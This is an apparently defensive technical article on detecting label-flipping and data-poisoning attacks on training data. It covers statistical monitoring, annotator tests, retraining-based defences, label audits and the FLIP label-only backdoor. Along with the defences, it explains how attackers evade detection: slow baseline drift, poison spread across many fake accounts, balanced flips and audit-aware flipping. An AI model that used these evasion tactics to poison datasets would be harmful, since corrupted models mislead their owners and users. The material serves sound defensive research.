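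| Spam labels | 214 | 203 | 221 | 208 | 197 | 219 | 212 | 206 | 224 | 209 | 216 |
| $S_t$ | 9 | 7 | 23 | 26 | 18 | 32 | 39 | 40 | 59 | 63 | 74 |

The sum crosses the threshold in batch 11, although no single batch came near 238. The last batch at which the sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the change began, so the owner can start looking there.

To choose k and h, the owner compares average run lengths. SAS, another software company, defines this as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Siegmund's approximation gives it as

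$$ARL\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta=\delta-k,\quad b=h+1.166$$

where $\delta$ is the real change and all quantities are in standard deviations. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.79 after the attack and zero before it, k is 0.395 and h is 5. The rule therefore takes about 12 batches to detect the attack and raises a false alarm about once in 400 clean batches. The single-batch alarm is somewhat stricter, with a false alarm about once in 550. But even if the owner lowered its threshold to match the CUSUM's false-alarm rate, it would take more than 40 batches to detect the attack.

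By the twelfth batch, the attacker has placed about 120 false labels. A more patient attacker who adds only two per batch would not trigger the alarm for about 130 batches, and would have placed about 260 false labels by then. That may be enough for an attack that needs a fixed number of samples, as some do.

The formula above detects only increases. A mirror-image sum detects decreases, and running both roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

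### Testing each contributor

If all contributors receive a random selection of the same material, the number of positive labels from a contributor who labels $n_a$ items follows a binomial distribution with the source's usual share p:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n_a}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n_a-x}$$

The binomial test is the exact multinomial test with two classes. If an annotator marks 30 of 100 emails as spam where 20% is normal, the p-value is 0.017. The owner can calculate this normal share from all the other annotators' labels, so that annotators don't influence the standard their own work is tested against.

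For one annotator chosen in advance, a p-value of 0.017 would be fairly strong evidence. But testing 1,000 honest annotators at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms, and about 17 of the annotators would have a p-value of 0.017 or less. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The test then flags an annotator only if their p-value is at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.

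This reduces the test's power. At that cut-off, a contributor with 1,000 labels has to shift their share by about six percentage points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. With 100 labels, the shift has to be more than 20 points.

The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 is less strict. It limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged annotators, not the chance of having any at all. With m annotators and a tolerated share q, the owner does the following:

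1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest rank i for which $p_{(i)}\le iq/m$.
3. Flag the annotators at that rank and all smaller ranks.

With m = 1,000 and q = 5%, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.00005 for each one after it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00004, 0.00016, 0.00018 and 0.0011, and no later one meets its limit. The third is above its limit of 0.00015, but the fourth is below its limit of 0.00020, so the procedure flags the first four. Bonferroni would flag only the first two. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and for some kinds of dependence.

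An owner can also run a CUSUM for each annotator, but false alarms again add up. With 1,000 annotators, a rule that gives one false alarm per 400 batches produces an average of 2.5 false alarms per round.

### Error patterns from items labelled more than once

An annotator can also hide flipped labels by keeping their own totals unchanged. If they label 50 of their 200 spam emails legitimate and 50 of their 800 legitimate emails spam, their spam count is still 200, so the binomial test doesn't detect the flips. Other people's labels for the same emails can reveal them.

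Nobody knows the true labels for certain, so the owner has to estimate them together with the annotators' error rates. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 for combining several doctors' assessments of the same patients. It estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, in which $C^{(a)}_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator a gives label i to an item whose true class is j.

1. For each item, take the share of votes for each class as the initial probability that this is the true class.
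2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their labels with these probabilities. An item with a 70% probability of being spam counts as 0.7 of a spam email and 0.3 of a legitimate one.
3. Estimate the overall class shares $q_j$ by averaging the probabilities over all items.
4. Recompute the probabilities for each item. If annotator a gave it the label $\ell_a$, then

$$P(\text{true class}=j)\;\propto\;q_j\prod_a C^{(a)}_{\ell_a j}$$

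5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The method gives more weight to reliable annotators. Suppose half of all emails are spam. Two annotators who are each right 60% of the time call an email spam, and a third who is right 95% of the time calls it legitimate. The weight for spam is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009, and the weight for legitimate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076. The email therefore has an 89% probability of being legitimate, even though two of the three annotators called it spam.

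For the annotator with balanced flips, the estimated matrix should show about 75% accuracy on spam and 94% on legitimate email. The strength of this evidence depends on how many items have several labels. If other people also labeled only 100 of the annotator's emails, about 20 of those emails would be spam, and the annotator would have mislabeled about five of the 20. An honest annotator who mislabels 5% of spam would get five or more of the 20 wrong 0.26% of the time. This is good evidence against a single suspect, but it would not be statistically significant after correcting for tests of 1,000 annotators.

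The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given an item's true class. Two annotators violate this assumption if they agree to label one sender's spam as legitimate. If an honest third annotator labels it spam, the method may accept the pair's label and count the honest one as a mistake. Difficult items have a similar effect without collusion, because many honest annotators get them wrong in the same way.

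### Retraining without one source

An owner who has no repeated labels can still measure how a contributor's data affect a trained model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) described a version of this called "reject on negative impact" (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. It was a defence against an attack that used spam full of ordinary words to corrupt the SpamBayes filter's training data. In their experiments, 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

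To test an email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained the filter on the 20 with and without the suspect email, and counted its mistakes on the 50. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They kept the training set small because a single email among 10,000 would have hardly any measurable effect.

Every type of attack email reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by an average of at least 6.8 out of 50. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails without a false alarm. However, Nelson and colleagues described the experiment as preliminary, and the attack emails were extreme, some containing a whole English dictionary.

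RONI failed against a more focused attack, which makes the filter block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The attack emails contain words that the target email is likely to use, so they barely reduce the filter's accuracy on the validation messages. Tests based on overall accuracy miss backdoors for the same reason.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, test all the samples from a source together. They divide the data into segments by provenance, the recorded origin of each sample, such as a sensor, a firmware version or a user account. For each segment, they train one model with it and one without it, then compare the models' accuracy on trusted samples. If the model trained without the segment is more accurate, they permanently remove the segment. This method requires one comparison per source instead of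 one per sample, and a source's poisoned samples have a larger effect together than individually.

The experiments simulated devices that each sent either only genuine data or only poisoned data. The baseline was an improved version of RONI that tests samples one at a time. The table shows average accuracy for a two-class problem, where guessing gives 50%.

| Samples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Improved RONI | Testing by source | All poison removed |
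|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |

Testing by source was worse than no defence when there were 50 samples per device and a tenth of the devices were compromised. Baracaldo and colleagues attribute such results to false alarms, which do more harm when each one discards a larger block of good data. The rule is prone to false alarms because it removes a source if accuracy improves even slightly without it.

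A significance test would help in deciding whether to discard a source. Suppose that leaving out a source corrects nine of the model's mistakes on the trusted samples and introduces three new ones. If the source were harmless, each of these 12 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, and a split at least this uneven would occur 15% of the time. That is too weak a reason to discard the source. A source with only a few samples may change too few predictions for the test to reach significance at all.

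The trusted set also has to be large enough. In one experiment with 1,000 training samples, the method needed at least 120 trusted samples to do better than no defence, and detection was nearly perfect with 280.

Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for owners with no trusted data. They split every source's samples into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, they leave its samples out of both halves. In a small simulation, removing the poison only from the training data lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poisoned evaluation samples counted as mistakes. Removing it from the evaluation data too raised the accuracy to 93%, which showed that the source was poisoned. They left a fuller evaluation to future work.

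Both versions assume that sources act independently. If two sources supply the same poison, removing one may hardly change the accuracy because the other remains. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) treats the inclusion of a source like a treatment in a randomised experiment, which can reduce this problem. The owner trains models on many random combinations of sources, some of which will lack both poisoned sources, and estimates each source's effect from all the models. The paper criticises RONI for needing too many samples and for not specifying how to choose the subsets.

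Other successors start from an error already noticed in the model's output. *Poison Forensics* (2021) traces a misclassified input back to the training samples responsible, and provenance records can then lead to their source. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also uses an affected test input to identify training samples, and retraining without them removes the attack. These methods avoid RONI's failure on focused attacks, but they work only after a poisoned model has made a mistake.

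*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) sets a higher standard for filtering before training, which is that a defence starting from clean data should keep out enough poison that the attack cannot succeed. RONI and the provenance method do not guarantee this.

### Slow changes to the baseline

All these comparisons need an expected value, and an attacker who can influence that value may avoid detection. Owners often recalculate the expected share from recent batches because genuine shares change over time. Suppose the owner of the email dataset uses the average of the last ten batches, and the attacker increases the number of false spam labels per batch by one every two batches. The newest batch is on average 2.75 labels above the moving baseline, well within the CUSUM's allowance of five. After 100 batches, the share of spam labels has risen from 20% to 25%.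 With a fixed baseline of 20%, the same CUSUM would typically raise an alarm after about 25 batches.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated such an attack on a detector of unusual network traffic. The detector learned the main patterns of normal traffic and flagged deviations from them. The attacker added junk traffic during training so that the detector would later miss denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of these attacks. It missed 24% after a week in which the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week, the detector missed half of the attacks after three weeks. The same group developed a defence for this detector in *Antidote* (2009).

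A simple precaution is to compare label shares with a fixed baseline from a verified snapshot as well as with the moving baseline. Comparison with the fixed baseline will also trigger alarms after genuine changes, so someone has to check a random sample of the new labels before accepting a new baseline.

### Fake accounts and unusual contributors

Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter with false labels, by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". At least four large-scale attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how many accounts took part or whether the filter got worse.

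Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Either measure stops a few busy accounts from dominating the training data, but it also gives attackers a reason to use more accounts. He notes that limits on how often people can probe a system have similarly helped create an active black market in accounts and IP addresses.

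Testing each contributor separately has little power against an attack spread across many small accounts. Suppose 1,000 fake accounts each label ten emails, two of which are spam. Half of the accounts label everything legitimate, and the other half label two extra emails as spam. The 2,000 false labels leave the overall spam share unchanged. If 20% of all emails are spam, an honest account labeling ten at random would have no spam labels 11% of the time and four or more 12% of the time, so no single fake account looks suspicious. Grouping accounts by registration date or IP address range may restore some power if the fake accounts share either.

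Assigning every email to three randomly chosen accounts is more reliable, but it triples the number of labels needed. If 1% of labels come from fake accounts, about 0.03% of emails will receive two fake labels, and a majority vote will correct most of those that receive one. This only works where the owner decides who labels each email, whereas Gmail's users choose which emails they label.

Honest contributors can look suspicious because they receive different material. An annotator who handles customer complaints may see far more spam than a colleague who handles invoices. If honest annotators' true shares vary around 20% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the five-point shift in the opening example is about 1.5 standard deviations instead of almost four. To account for this, the owner can compare each annotator only with others on the same queue, or use a trusted classifier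 to estimate each annotator's expected share from the emails themselves, as in the check for label shift.

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), conducted at the security company F-Secure, examines a system that combines data from many computers. Each computer reports how often one program starts another, and the system treats rare combinations as suspicious. An attacker can submit false counts to make a malicious combination look common. The tests used 3,149 computers, one of them under the attacker's control. Discarding the highest 10% of the counts for each combination did not stop the attack, because at most five honest computers had reported the malicious combinations. Discarding half of the counts, or using the median, stopped it.

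However, a report on the same research by Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, found that spreading the attack over a few computers defeated these methods too. The methods also made the combined model much worse when honest computers had very different data. A method that sorted the computers into two clusters and rejected the smaller one did not fully avoid either problem, since it flagged many honest computers, especially when there was little or no poisoning.

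## Testing whether each label fits its sample

Balanced flips leave the class counts unchanged, but each one still produces a wrong label. A label audit looks for these labels by scoring how badly each sample's label fits its content, and it doesn't need an expected class balance. The owner can then inspect, relabel or delete the samples with the highest scores.

Most audits compare samples by the numeric features that a trained network (an encoder) computes from them, rather than by raw pixels or words. Similar samples have similar features. The owner has to choose the features, the formula that turns them into a score, and the number of samples to remove.

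### Disagreement with neighbours

The oldest kind of audit compares a sample's label with the labels of the most similar samples. If all the feature lists are scaled to length one, the similarity of two samples is the sum of the products of their corresponding features. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and identical lists have a similarity of 1.

Let $N_k(i)$ be the k samples most similar to sample i, not counting i itself, and let $y_i$ be the label of sample i. The disagreement score is the share of these neighbours that have a different label:

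$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf{1}[y_j\neq y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise.

Suppose an attacker has flipped sample 3 of the twelve photographs from "cat" to "dog" and sample 9 from "dog" to "cat". With k = 5, the neighbours of sample 3 might be these:

| Neighbour of sample 3 | Similarity | Label | Differs from "dog" |
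|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 5 | 0.97 | cat | 1 |
| Sample 1 | 0.95 | cat | 1 |
| Sample 6 | 0.94 | cat | 1 |
| Sample 2 | 0.91 | cat | 1 |
| Sample 11 | 0.83 | dog | 0 |

Four of sample 3's five neighbours have a different label, so its score is 0.8. With its original label, it would have scored 0.2. The flip also adds 0.2 to the score of every correctly labelled cat that has sample 3 among its neighbours. If an attacker flips many similar samples to the same label, their scores fall because they have each other as neighbours and their labels match.

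A common rule is to remove every sample whose score is above 0.5. This rule can remove correctly labelled samples from rare classes. If a class has only five samples and k is 20, at least 16 of each sample's neighbours must come from other classes, so even a correctly labelled sample scores at least 0.8. A smaller k reduces this problem but makes the score depend more on chance.

The owner can also correct suspicious labels instead of deleting the samples, as Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) propose in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. The owner finds the most common label among a sample's k neighbours. If the share of neighbours with this label is at least a threshold η, set between 0.5 and 1, the sample receives that label. In the example, the share of "cat" is 0.8, so sample 3 gets its "cat" label back at any threshold up to 0.8. The owner can repeat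 the procedure until no labels change.

Paudice and colleagues tested this on three two-class problems (breast cancer diagnosis, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam), with 100 training samples each. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and repeatedly flipped the label whose change did the most damage. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 for cancer, 6.0 for digits and 4.5 for spam. Relabelling with η = 0.5 brought the error back to about its original level for cancer and spam, and slightly above it for digits. However, they used 100 trusted samples to choose k.

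Relabelling made the classifier slightly worse when there was no attack. Paudice and colleagues suggest this is because the rule changes some correct labels, for instance where the two classes overlap. A higher threshold changes fewer labels but leaves more of the attacker's flips in place. The experiment also favoured the defence, because the most damaging flips tend to lie far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours have the correct label. Paudice and colleagues did not test attackers who try to avoid detection, which they left to later work.

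### Distance to class prototypes

Another score compares each sample with the average of every class. The prototype $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of all samples labelled c, scaled to length one. If $f_i$ is the feature list of sample i, its score is

$$p(i)=\max_c\,\langle f_i,\mu_c\rangle-\langle f_i,\mu_{y_i}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the similarity defined above. The score shows how much better the best-fitting class matches the sample than its own label does. If sample 3 has a similarity of 0.92 to the cat prototype and 0.61 to the dog prototype, it scores 0.31 with the label "dog" and zero with the label "cat".

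The prototypes come from the suspect labels, so cats relabelled as dogs pull the dog prototype towards the cats. To reduce this effect, Dey and Islam compute each prototype, drop the 20% of the class farthest from it, and average the rest to get a new prototype.

The prototype score can rank suspicious samples more finely than the neighbour score, which has only k + 1 possible values. In one of Dey and Islam's tests with 50,000 images and k = 20, the neighbour score was at its maximum of 1 for 396 images, so it could not be used to decide which of them to examine first. But a prototype may be a poor summary of a class with several distinct appearances, such as umbrellas, which can be open or closed.

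### Classifier predictions and training loss

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, uses a classifier's predictions and is the standard method for finding mislabelled data. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this until every sample has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.
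2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all samples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Find the classes whose predicted probability for a sample reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable one.
4. Flag the sample if the chosen class differs from its label.

The thresholds are lower for classes that are harder to recognise. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for cats and 0.60 for foxes. The method flags a photograph labelled "dog" if its predicted probability for "fox" is 0.70, but not if that probability is for "cat".

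An owner who has already trained a model can treat samples with a high training loss as suspicious, which takes almost no extra computation. For a classifier, the loss of a sample is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its label. A label with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9.

Training loss becomes less useful for finding wrong labels as the network memorises them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 39.4% of which were wrong in the audited sample. The model's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the training data, but with only 0.6% after 40 passes. The neighbour test also failed when it used the same model's features. The share of images whose neighbours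 mostly had a different label fell from 45% to 9%.

Researchers often summarise an audit by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect audit has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AUROC of the training loss fell from 0.98 after two passes to 0.76 after 40.

Their own method uses the gradient of each sample, which lists the changes to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that sample. The gradient of a memorised sample is small, but its pattern still depends on the sample's content and label. The method ignores the gradient's size and compares its pattern with the average pattern of each class. It flags a sample if the pattern fits better after a switch to the most similar other class.

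On the fully trained model, the gradient method had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.967 for confident learning. Confident learning required four extra trainings, which took about 23 minutes, while the gradient method took 14 seconds for 5,000 images. The gradient method did better than confident learning when the wrong labels came from similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs, with an AUROC of 0.992 compared with 0.919. It was much weaker on text, where its AUROC averaged 0.723 over nine experiments. Li and colleagues tested human mistakes and simulated errors, but not labels that an attacker had chosen to cause a particular behaviour.

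### A backdoor made only of label flips

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) introduced the FLIP attack in *Label Poisoning Is All You Need* with two situations in mind. A company might pay anonymous workers to label its images, or it might train a model on labels produced by someone else's model. In both cases, the company may believe it is safe because it controls the images.

An ordinary backdoor attack adds a trigger to some training images and labels them with the attacker's class. FLIP trains models on data poisoned this way, then looks for labels that would make training on the original images change a model similarly. It keeps a limited number of the strongest label changes. Jha and colleagues used FLIP to change 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The trained model assigned 99.4% of the test images with the trigger to the attacker's class, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage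 points.

Dey and Islam's main attacks flipped 3% of the labels and used a faint wave pattern over the whole image as the trigger. The truck-to-deer attack lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.6% to 89.5%.

### The same test with different features

Many defences against backdoors examine the features of a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam wanted to know whether these defences perform poorly against FLIP because of their tests or because of the features. They kept the flipped labels, audit formulas and performance measures the same, and changed only the source of the features.

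Dey and Islam took one set of features from ResNet-32, a small image classifier they had trained on the poisoned labels. A second set came from the same type of network trained on the correct labels. This set served only as a control, because an owner with the correct labels does not need an audit. The third set came from DINOv2, a public image encoder whose developers trained it on other images without labels. Dey and Islam did not train DINOv2 further, so the attacker's labels could not affect its features.

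The table shows the results for the attack that makes the model classify dogs as cats. AUPRC, another measure of an audit's ranking, is roughly the share of real flips among the highest-scoring samples, averaged as the owner moves down the list and finds more flips. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of 0.03 here, because 3% of the labels are flipped.

| Source of the features | Neighbour audit, AUROC | Neighbour audit, AUPRC | Trimmed prototype audit, AUPRC |
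|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The neighbour audit was barely better than guessing when it used the poisoned classifier's features. Features from the control classifier, which was trained on correct labels, worked almost perfectly, so classifier features are not inherently unsuitable for finding wrong labels. Training on the poisoned labels had moved the features of many dog images labelled as cats close to those of real cat images, so the false labels no longer looked wrong. A larger version of DINOv2 did better than the small one, with an AUPRC of 0.87 for the prototype audit.

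The poisoned model's training loss was also poor at identifying flipped labels. To catch 90% of the flips this way, the owner would have had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half of the dataset. The prototype audit with DINOv2 features would have required deleting 2,082.

Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier once. A defence that uses the suspect model's features needs a full training run before it can start and a second on the cleaned data.

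### What each defence deletes

Dey and Islam also compared the prototype audit with three older defences that look for an unusual group of samples within each class:

- **Spectral signatures** finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the samples that lie farthest from the average in that direction.
- **Activation clustering** divides the features of each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious.
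- **SPECTRE** first estimates the normal average and spread of the features with methods that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that an unusual group stands out more clearly.

Jha and colleagues tested three defences against FLIP and recommended SPECTRE. Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE can stop the attack but found that it does so by deleting a fifth of every class. The table gives averages over three training runs on the remaining data. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

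| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

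The prototype audit counted the images for which more than half of the neighbours in DINOv2's features had a different label, and deleted that many images, so the number deleted did not depend on knowing the poison rate.

The difference is larger if we count only the correctly labelled images each method removed while catching 90% of the flips. For the truck-to-deer attack, the prototype audit removed 69, SPECTRE 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. For the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE and spectral signatures didn't reach 90% even after deleting half of every class. These figures help compare the methods, but an owner couldn't stop at exactly 90% without knowing which labels the attacker flipped.

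SPECTRE is much more efficient when the defender specifies which class received the false labels. When dog images were relabelled as cats, it then found 83% of the flips but also flagged 1,739 correctly labelled images, similar to the prototype audit. Dey and Islam assume that no defender knows which class to specify, but an owner who knows the expected class balance can identify it from the surplus of cat labels.

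Within the cat class, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 with the poisoned classifier's features but 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned classifier had learned to respond to the trigger, which created the separate group that clustering relies on. DINOv2 had not, so its clusters reflected other differences between the images. Independent features therefore help audits that compare a sample with its label, but not necessarily other defences.

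### Detection scores and protection

A better detection score does not guarantee a safer model. Dey and Islam used each of five audits to select 2,728 images to delete from the dog-to-cat dataset, then trained a new model on what remained. All five audits used DINOv2 features.

| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
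| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

The two prototype audits had the lowest AUROC but gave the best protection. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, whereas deletion affects only the top 2,728. An audit can have a high AUROC because it ranks most correct labels near the bottom, even if many others are mixed with the flipped labels at the top. Confident learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype audit on two of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam tested.

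AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list and separates the prototype audits from the rest, but it doesn't predict attack success exactly either. The neighbour similarity audit, which weighs neighbours by how similar they are, had a higher AUPRC than simple disagreement but left the attack slightly more successful. Trimming the prototypes also raised AUPRC and left the attack slightly more successful. These two differences in attack success are only about three percentage points, similar to the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence. The difference of more than 40 points between confident learning and the prototype audits is much more convincing.

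To compare audits, a dataset owner could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data, run each audit, and measure the attack's success after retraining. This takes one training run per audit, and the result may not hold for a different attack.

### Attacks that survive the audit

The prototype audit completely removed the truck-to-deer backdoor, but not the other three. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time for dog to cat, 24.4% for cat to dog and 24.6% for car to truck. Some of these successes are ordinary misclassifications, since a model trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

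Overlap between some classes probably explains the difference. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs for which at least half of the neighbours were cats. By the same measure, 82 cats had dogs for neighbours and 72 cars had trucks, but no trucks had deer. A flipped label hardly looks suspicious where classes overlap. The size of the overlap did not predict how much of the attack survived, as the results for the three overlapping pairs are almost identical. Of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 29 have no overlap by this measure, and Dey and Islam tested only one of them.

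The results were much worse when the attacker knew about the audit. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the labels flipped by an attacker trying to avoid it, while the neighbour audit found 58.5% of them.

However, finding more flips did not clearly make the model safer. In a related test, the owner deleted 5% of the data. The neighbour audit caught 45% of the flips and the prototype audit caught 28%, but the attack still succeeded 22% and 24% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Deletion had lowered the success rate by only four or five percentage points in either case. Avoiding detection had already weakened the attack, which succeeds about 95% of the time when the attacker ignores the audit.

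These results need not conflict with *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, which claims to prove that any effective attack using a trigger is statistically detectable. That paper guarantees only that its test does better than guessing, and only for a data source that was clean at some earlier time. The owner in Dey and Islam's setting has no clean data to compare with.

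Dey and Islam acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one type of classifier and one poison rate, and that only one of their two triggers worked properly. The other succeeded 32% of the time, compared with almost 100% in the original work, although they used one corner patch instead of four. They tested deleting suspicious samples, but not relabelling them or giving them less weight. Their informed attacker could choose which labels to flip but not redesign the rest of the attack, so a more capable attacker might do better.

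They consider the choice of images the most important limitation. DINOv2's training data included web images similar to those in CIFAR-10, and its features classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly by comparison with labelled neighbours. DINOv2 may separate the classes much less well in medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection photographs. An owner can roughly estimate this by testing how well the features classify a few hundred samples with trusted labels.

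### Judging a whole dataset

A label audit always lists the most suspicious samples, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Diva, a method from *Poison Is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023), instead tests whether the dataset as a whole is poisoned. It compares a classifier's apparent accuracy on the suspect data with an estimate of its accuracy on clean data.

Carefully designed label flips can be easy for a classifier to learn. If the training and evaluation data both contain such flips, the classifier may appear accurate while making many mistakes on clean data. Random flips lower accuracy on the poisoned evaluation data and on clean data by similar amounts.

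The owner first trains Diva on other datasets:

1. Collect many labelled datasets and set aside a clean test portion of each.
2. Make several versions of the remaining data, some with attacks of different strengths, some with random label errors and some unchanged.
3. For each version, calculate more than two dozen measures of how difficult the classification problem is, such as how much the classes overlap.
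4. Train a classifier on each version and record its accuracy on the clean test portion.
5. Fit a regression that predicts this accuracy from the difficulty measures.

To check a new dataset, the owner measures a classifier's accuracy on it, usually by cross-validation, and uses the regression to predict the accuracy on clean data. Diva raises an alarm if the observed accuracy exceeds the prediction by more than a threshold. Chang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to a chosen percentage of the observed accuracy. If that percentage is 5% and the observed accuracy is 90%, the threshold is 4.5 percentage points, so Diva would raise an alarm if the predicted accuracy were 80% but not if it were 87%.

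The prediction's typical error on ten real datasets was between 10 and 12 percentage points, more than twice the threshold in this example. In their main comparison, Chang and colleagues therefore chose a threshold that let 98% of the clean datasets pass. With that threshold, Diva detected strong attacks more often than weak ones, and its false-alarm rate rose as the researchers added random label errors.

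They also turned the relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues into a test of whole datasets. The test flagged a dataset when the method changed too many of its labels, but it had trouble telling difficult datasets from poisoned ones. Among difficult datasets, it correctly passed only about half as many clean ones as Diva did.

Diva is meant to detect attacks that substantially reduce accuracy, and Chang and colleagues tested it only on two-class problems. One of their attacks reduced accuracy by just 6.6% on a difficult dataset at a poison rate of 30%, and they regard such a case as a failed attack that Diva need not detect. Backdoors are a more serious gap because they can succeed with little loss of accuracy. In Dey and Islam's experiment, FLIP's backdoor worked almost every time but reduced ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points, far less than Diva's typical error.

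### Honest errors and correctly labelled poison

A label audit also flags accidental labeling errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that about 10.5% of the documents in a collection of 400,000 scans had wrong labels, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Even without an attack, a perfect audit would flag about 42,000 documents, many of them in the same class. If an attacker flipped another 4,000 labels, those documents would make up less than a tenth of all those flagged.

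The source of the flagged labels may be more informative. The owner can use the binomial test for contributors to check whether any contributor has an unusual number of flagged labels. If an audit flags 5% of all labels but 100 of one contributor's 1,000, this is strong evidence that the contributor's labels are unusual, though it doesn't show whether the contributor is dishonest, careless or working from different instructions.

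There may be no suitable public encoder for sensor readings, tables and security logs. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, propose using a language model for data from wearable devices. They give the model the readings and the recorded activity, such as walking or sitting, and prompt it to reason as an expert about whether the two match. The prompt contains either no examples or a few, and the model can suggest a corrected label. They report that their earlier version without examples was better at detecting poisoned samples than at correcting them. Like DINOv2, the model has the advantage of not learning from the suspect labels, but it also has to interpret the readings well enough to recognise a false label.

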